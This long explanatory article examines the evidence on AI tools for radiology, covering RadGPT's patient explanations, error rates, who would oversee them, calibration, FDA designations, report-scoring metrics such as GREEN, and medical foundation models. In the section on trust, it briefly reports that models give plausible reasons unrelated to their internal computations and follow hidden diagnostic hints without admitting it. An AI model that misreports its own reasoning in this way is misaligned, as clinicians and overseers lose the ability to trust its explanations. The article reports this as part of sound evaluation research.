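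The health system that Pollock and colleagues studied did roughly 600,000 outpatient examinations a year. If an LLM rewrote every one of those reports and made serious errors in nine of every 1,000, more than 5,000 patients a year would receive an explanation with a mistake that could affect their care. Many would learn of the mistake at their next appointment, but some would not.

These rates may not carry over to RadGPT, which none of the 38 studies tested. Its design should prevent some of the omissions, since the original report stays in view. Many of the studies used GPT-3.5, an older model whose accuracy clinicians rated at 4.09, against 4.77 for GPT-4, and current models are much stronger than both. But a patient may open five explanations and then chat for ten minutes, which gives the model more chances to be wrong than rewriting one report does. Alabed and colleagues counted faulty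 reports, and Herwald's raters judged explanations and answers one at a time. If 1% of explanations were faulty, independently of one another, about 5% of patients who opened five would see a faulty one.

RadGPT's lack of serious errors in 30 reports doesn't establish that it is safer than the systems in the review, though Langlotz may be right about it. A tool with the same rate of serious errors as those systems, 0.9% of reports, would process 30 reports without a serious error about 76% of the time.

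Hallucinations are also only part of the problem. An explanation can contain only true sentences and still mislead by leaving out the word "suspicious" or making a cancer sound like a cyst. Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a recent evaluation of several language models at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, on medical reports in general. The remaining problems were oversimplification, incoherence and hallucinations, and the conclusion in November 2026 was still that people need to oversee the output.

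### Who would check the explanations?

Alabed and colleagues also conclude that safe use "requires human oversight". This is hard to reconcile with the RadGPT paper's phrase "without further human curation", and Langlotz is an author of both papers. It is reasonable to argue that short explanations of single terms need less supervision than whole rewritten reports, but the argument needs an error rate for RadGPT from a large enough sample.

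The obvious form of oversight is for a clinician to read each explanation before the patient does. Alabed and colleagues suggest this but concede that the extra work might make it impractical in most radiology departments. By Langlotz's workforce estimates, AI explanations would save a radiologist about 22 seconds in a ten-hour day, and checking one explanation could use that up. A radiologist who approved hundreds of well-written explanations a week would also be prone to automation bias, as with drafts. A supervised RadGPT would therefore take more of radiologists' time than it saved, so its benefits to patients would have to justify using it.

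It is also unclear who would check RadGPT's explanations. Radiologists are better placed to spot a technical mistake, while the doctor who ordered the scan knows what the result means for the patient. Checking also takes time. If the report were released while the explanation was held back, patients would have only the original report, and perhaps ChatGPT, during the hours when RadGPT was supposed to help them with the jargon.

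In research that the review cites, patients supported AI explanations as long as a clinician supervised them, and they wanted to see the original report and the simplified version side by side. RadGPT's links come close to providing that side-by-side view.

### Release and patient studies

Langlotz said in November 2025 that his group was "about to" make RadGPT available to anyone who wanted a radiology report explained. A year later, there is no sign of a public release or a published test in which patients used it.

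Explanations of this kind are reaching patients anyway. In July 2026 the American College of Radiology, a professional society, announced a two-page patient handout on what an AI-generated report summary is and isn't. According to RT Medical's *The ACR decided to explain AI before patients ask*, the college asked its members to use the handout wherever automated summaries are already available.

Researchers have also begun to test explanations on larger groups of patients. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) evaluates three LLMs, first on 320 reports and then with 800 patients in a clinical setting. All three made the reports significantly more readable. A readable report can still be wrong, so this result bears more on RadGPT's usefulness than on its safety.

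A 2026 study at Emory University, also in the Journal of the American College of Radiology, comes closest to RadGPT's design. According to the software vendor RT Medical, the team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build a web application with report summaries, clickable terms and explanatory videos, and tried it with 100 patients. The patients reported understanding their results better. Self-reports are weak evidence of understanding, because a patient who has read a clear but false explanation will also feel better informed. Alabed and colleagues want future studies to ask patients questions about what they have read. Clinicians at Emory also edited the summaries before patients saw them, so the study provides little evidence of how patients would fare with unchecked explanations.

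## What evidence Langlotz wants before and after a model is used

### Trust and trustworthiness

When Tal Behar asked how to measure explainability so that clinicians would trust AI, Langlotz replied that AI models "can be persuasive but wrong". He therefore distinguishes trust, which people sometimes misplace, from trustworthiness. He named four things that can make a system trustworthy: randomised trials showing that patients do better, governance that checks the system in each new setting, accurate explanations, and well-calibrated confidence. Unlike the evidence from trials and governance, the explanations and confidence come from the model itself, so someone has to test them before relying on them.

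A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches 90% confidence to 100 findings, about 90 should be correct, and if only 70 are, it is overconfident. Calibration would help a radiologist decide which statements to recheck. Suppose a day's drafts contain 150 statements at 99% confidence and 50 at 80%. If the model is calibrated, the first group should contain one or two errors and the second about ten, so a radiologist who rechecks only the second group, a quarter of the statements, will come across most of the errors. The one or two in the first group would be harder to catch, because the radiologist would be tempted to skip statements marked 99%.

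A calibrated model can still be useless. If 5% of a hospital's X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that gives every patient a 5% chance of having one is perfectly calibrated.

Radiologists' own wording is not a reliable guide to their accuracy either. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues, including last author Langlotz, recorded 501 radiologists and trainees reasoning aloud about chest X-rays. They sounded confident but disagreed with the original report in 23.0% of readings, and hedged but agreed with it in another 22.7%. Hedging words are a crude measure of confidence, and the original report may sometimes have been wrong.

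The same team had three radiologists rate explanations for 300 X-rays without knowing who or what had produced them. On factual accuracy, the human explanations scored 4.88 out of 5. Among the models, GPT 5.2 scored highest at 4.19, MedGemma 1.5 scored 4.12, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest at 3.83. GPT and Claude models released since then may do better.

Even a factually correct explanation may not be the real reason for a model's answer. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier findings that models often give plausible reasons unrelated to their internal computations, and that some score well on image benchmarks without receiving any image. *RadAgent* (2026) describes a test for this, in which researchers add a hint about the diagnosis to the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the model acknowledges the hint. A model that follows the hint without mentioning it has given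 a false account of its reasoning.

### The 2024 RSNA address

In his president's address on 1 December 2024, Langlotz told two versions of a story about a patient called Lane, according to Radiology Business' *RSNA president offers 6 ingredients for a ‘better AI future’*. In 2015, the first reading of Lane's chest CT after a bicycle accident missed her broken ribs. In the imagined version with AI, software finds the fractures, raises no false alarms and puts the findings into a report for the radiologist to review, and a chatbot explains the report to her at home. Because the AI makes no mistakes, the story doesn't show why the safeguards he went on to propose are needed.

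According to Antonopoulos, Langlotz wanted models to generally give reasons for their conclusions and indicate how certain those conclusions are. This would help when a draft presents a doubtful finding as firmly as a certain one. He also argued that US regulators focus too much on clearing products for sale and too little on what happens afterwards. Closer monitoring of deployed models could reveal one that did well in the company's tests but badly in hospitals.

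Langlotz wanted developers to publish model cards, which he compared to nutrition labels. His example was a model trained on adults that a hospital then uses on children. The hospital would learn of the problem from the card before buying the model, if the developer knew about the problem and disclosed it. A company that builds a drafting tool on someone else's language model may not know what data that model was trained on.

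Langlotz also called for a "Consumer Reports for AI", after the American magazine that tests household products. Companies' own figures show why buyers might want one. Cognita, which Langlotz advises, reports an 18% gain in efficiency from its chest X-ray model in preliminary data (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). A rival, Harrison.ai, reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. Nobody can tell whether Harrison.ai's product is better without testing both on the same scans with the same radiologists.

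For high-stakes uses, Langlotz wanted prospective clinical trials, which follow patients from the time the tool comes into use. These can show when a tool that is accurate on stored images leads doctors to make worse decisions. It isn't obvious whether drafting a routine X-ray report counts as high-stakes and so would need such a trial.

Finally, he wanted AI and quality experts at each site to track adverse events and check that the model stays accurate as conditions change. His examples were a new scanner, a clinic with a different mix of patients and a new strain of viral pneumonia. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonias and wrongly reports pneumonia in 10% of patients without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model reports 90 true cases and 90 false ones, so half of its positive reports are correct. At a clinic where only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia, it reports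 18 true cases and 98 false ones, so only 16% are correct. A stated confidence of 50% would be calibrated at the first site and far too high at the second.

This kind of monitoring takes staff that small hospitals may not have. In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed a consortium with the AI company Aidoc to share evidence and lessons on governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). The consortium may help with monitoring, but because it includes a vendor, it can't provide the independent comparisons Langlotz asked for.

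### US regulation since the address

Eleven days after the address, Langlotz gave a talk on health policy. His slides, *AI in Healthcare* (Langlotz, 2024), listed the problems that foundation models pose for regulators. Developers train these models on very broad data and adapt them to many tasks. A conventional detection tool answers one question about one kind of scan, but a foundation model accepts almost any input and can produce almost any text, so it is hard to define what the regulator is approving. The company selling the device may not control the model inside it, and the system may change after approval.

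The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 950 AI products by the time of that talk, 723 of them in radiology. By the end of 2025 the total was 1,430, with 1,094 in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

The FDA does not appear to have cleared any product to write radiology reports from images. Three such products have received its breakthrough designation, which gives a company priority and closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit it to sell the product. Cognita's chest X-ray model was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to get the designation, in March 2026. Aidoc's First Read followed in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

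Harrison.ai announced its own designation in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). The company said that its drafting tool was for investigational use only and that just 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. The FDA has cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is built on a foundation model, but that software detects and locates abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026).

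The FDA may be easing its rules for software that works only from text. Its updated guidance discusses a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis for a professional to review and finalise. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, a commentator, Lotter, thought the update could affect such tools but not software that analyses images directly, which the FDA still regulates as a medical device. The FDA's example has a professional check the text, so it doesn't obviously extend to a tool like RadGPT that explains reports to patients.

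Radiologists at Northwestern and users of Mosaic Drafting were working with AI drafts before any of the three designations. The part of Langlotz's programme on deployed models is therefore already urgent, and for now hospitals and practices are responsible for much of the work.

### Scoring a generated report

Trials are too slow for developers who want to compare versions of a model every week, so they use automatic scores. Most of these compare the generated report with one that a radiologist wrote about the same scan.

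The simplest scores count shared words, a weakness that Langlotz's team had tried to correct in 2019. If the radiologist wrote "There is no evidence of a left pneumothorax" and the model wrote "There is evidence of a left pneumothorax", all seven of the model's words would match, as would seven of the radiologist's eight. The F1 score, which combines those two shares, would be 0.93 out of 1 even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

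Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, with Langlotz among the authors, had a language model compare the findings instead. GPT-4 first marked the errors in 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, and the team used the results to train a smaller open model that hospitals can run without sending patient data elsewhere. It looks for false findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons with earlier scans that the radiologist did not make, and comparisons that the draft leaves out. It also judges whether each error is clinically significant. The score is

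GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

or zero if no findings match.

Suppose a radiologist reports a small left effusion, an enlarged heart, a breathing tube and no pneumothorax. The draft puts the effusion on the right, describes the heart correctly, rules out a pneumothorax and omits the tube. Two findings match. If GREEN counts the wrong side and the missing tube as significant errors, the score is 2 ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5. All significant errors count equally, so missing the tube would lower the score as much as missing a tumour.

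The team tested GREEN on 200 generated reports in which six radiologists had counted the errors. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of reports in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. GREEN reached 0.63, which means it ordered about 82 of every 100 pairs as the radiologists did, ignoring ties. BLEU, a common word-overlap score, reached 0.35. A count of all the errors GREEN found, significant or not, reached 0.79, close to the 0.81 between the radiologists.

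GREEN did less well when two radiologists picked the better of two reports. It matched their choice in 62% of cases, with a margin of error from 49% to 75%, so its true rate may be close to chance.

Some of GREEN's agreement with the radiologists may also come from the length of the reports. *RadRef* (2026), which proposes a score that needs no radiologist's report for comparison, found that length alone had a tau of 0.55 with the error counts in the same set of 200. Some patients have more findings to report, so their reports are longer and there is more to get wrong. When *RadRef* compared only reports on the same X-ray, GREEN's tau fell to 0.40, and GREEN correctly ordered 73.9% of the pairs it could separate.

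The problem is different for CT scans. *RadAgent* found that GREEN can heavily penalise a draft that focuses on abnormal findings when the radiologist's report also lists many normal ones. For example, if a draft gets all four abnormalities right but omits twelve normal statements, and GREEN counts each as a significant omission, it scores 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

Newer scores compare reports finding by finding. *RadMatch* (2026) reports a tau of 0.79, compared with 0.63 for GREEN. But *RadMatch* uses an error count, and GREEN's own error count had already reached a tau of 0.79 in 2024. *RadMatch* shows a clearer advance on CT scans of the body, where it agreed with radiologists on significant errors (0.45) about as well as they agreed with one another (0.40). GREEN is still used, for example in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*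 (November 2026).

Any score that treats one radiologist's report as the truth is also weakened by disagreement between radiologists. In *CheXthought*, the Fleiss' kappa for agreement between readers was 0.92 for pneumothorax but only 0.30 for pneumonia, so a draft that reports pneumonia can gain or lose marks depending on who read the scan. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) uses a better but slower method. Two radiologists went back to the images for 97 studies and graded the original findings by the same rules as the generated reports, without assuming that the originals were right.

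### A trial that measured treatment

Automatic scores can't show whether patients are better off. As an example of how to find that out, Langlotz points to a trial of an algorithm that he and his Stanford colleagues built to detect calcium in the coronary arteries, a sign of heart disease. Doctors usually measure this calcium with a dedicated heart scan, but chest CTs taken for other reasons also show it. According to his slides, Americans have about 20 million routine CTs a year that could be used this way, compared with 2 million dedicated scans.

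In the randomised trial, patients and their primary care doctors were automatically notified if the algorithm found significant calcium. More than 50% of these patients went on to take cholesterol-lowering drugs, compared with 7% of the group without the algorithm. It was right to test the notification along with the algorithm, because a finding helps patients only if someone acts on it. The trial measured treatment but not heart attacks or deaths, so Langlotz's statement that the algorithm could save "tens or hundreds of thousands of lives" is an extrapolation from the drugs' known effects.

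The algorithm detects one thing and does not write text, so its success is not evidence of whether a language model is safe. It is also much easier to test. A trial needs fewer than 20 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% versus 7%. But if 1% of signed reports contained a clinically significant error and drafts raised this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 7,700 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The blinded comparison at Northwestern had 400. Radiologists sign enough reports to make a larger trial possible, but someone would have to find the errors in them.

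### More data and the "ChatGPT moment"

Langlotz also hopes that better models will make fewer errors. In *Are you ready for the annual RSNA meeting?*, he told Iversen (2024) that he was waiting for a "ChatGPT moment", when developers train medical models on far more data. He said this would bring "some surprising capabilities". A year later he said developers had trained the leading general models on 100 times as much data as medical ones.

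Stanford's archive would only partly close that gap. Langlotz said that GatorTron, a medical language model, was trained on 82 billion units of text and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Stanford's health records would provide 260 billion, less than 2% of Llama 3's total. Images look more promising, with 1.5 billion at Stanford compared with about 6 billion for the image generator DALL-E.

In June 2026, Stanford was still preparing to train the model on its 1.8 petabytes of imaging data, according to Healthcare Innovation's *How Foundation Models Could Transform Radiology AI*. Langlotz hoped to have the first results in time for the RSNA meeting in November and to release an open version for non-commercial research within 12 to 18 months. There is no sign of published results yet.

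Merlin, one of Stanford's smaller models, matched or beat specialist models on more than 50,000 abdominal CT scans from several hospitals, none of them used to train it, according to Particle.news' *Stanford’s Merlin AI Delivers Specialist-Level Performance Across CT Tasks in Multi-Site Tests*. In tests of which scan belonged to a given diagnostic code, it ranked the scans correctly 81% of the time. *Pillar-0* (2025), a rival trained on about 155,000 scans, then outperformed Merlin and three other models by 8 to 16 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

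These tests mostly measure how well a model recognises disease, and better recognition doesn't always save time or make a report safer. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024), with Langlotz as senior author, found that the group's CheXagent model saved residents 36% of their time but saved experienced radiologists none. According to AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test*, a July 2026 review found that the evidence for such models still comes largely from benchmarks, past cases and controlled settings.

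Some evidence supports Langlotz's belief in hospital data. A model trained on one hospital's brain scans outperformed GPT-5 at reading them, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026). But the choice of data may matter more than the amount. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* found that as few as 30,000 local samples were enough to surpass openly available models on some tasks. Langlotz told the June seminar that his group could match a full dataset's accuracy with about a third of the data by cutting redundant scans and emphasising unusual ones.

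Langlotz described models that learn to recognise not a pneumothorax itself but the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. Such a model fails on the untreated patients who most need it. If most of the training scans with a pneumothorax also show a tube, the model will learn the same shortcut even from millions more scans from the same hospital. His group is working on ways to remove these correlations.

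ChatGPT is also an awkward precedent for reliability, because it surprised people with its fluency but made factual errors that prompted a warning from Langlotz in March 2023. A much larger medical model would probably make fewer errors, but rarer errors take more cases to measure. To be 95% confident that a model makes serious errors in fewer than one report in 1,000, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 reports and find no serious errors. For one in 10,000, it would need to check about 30,000.
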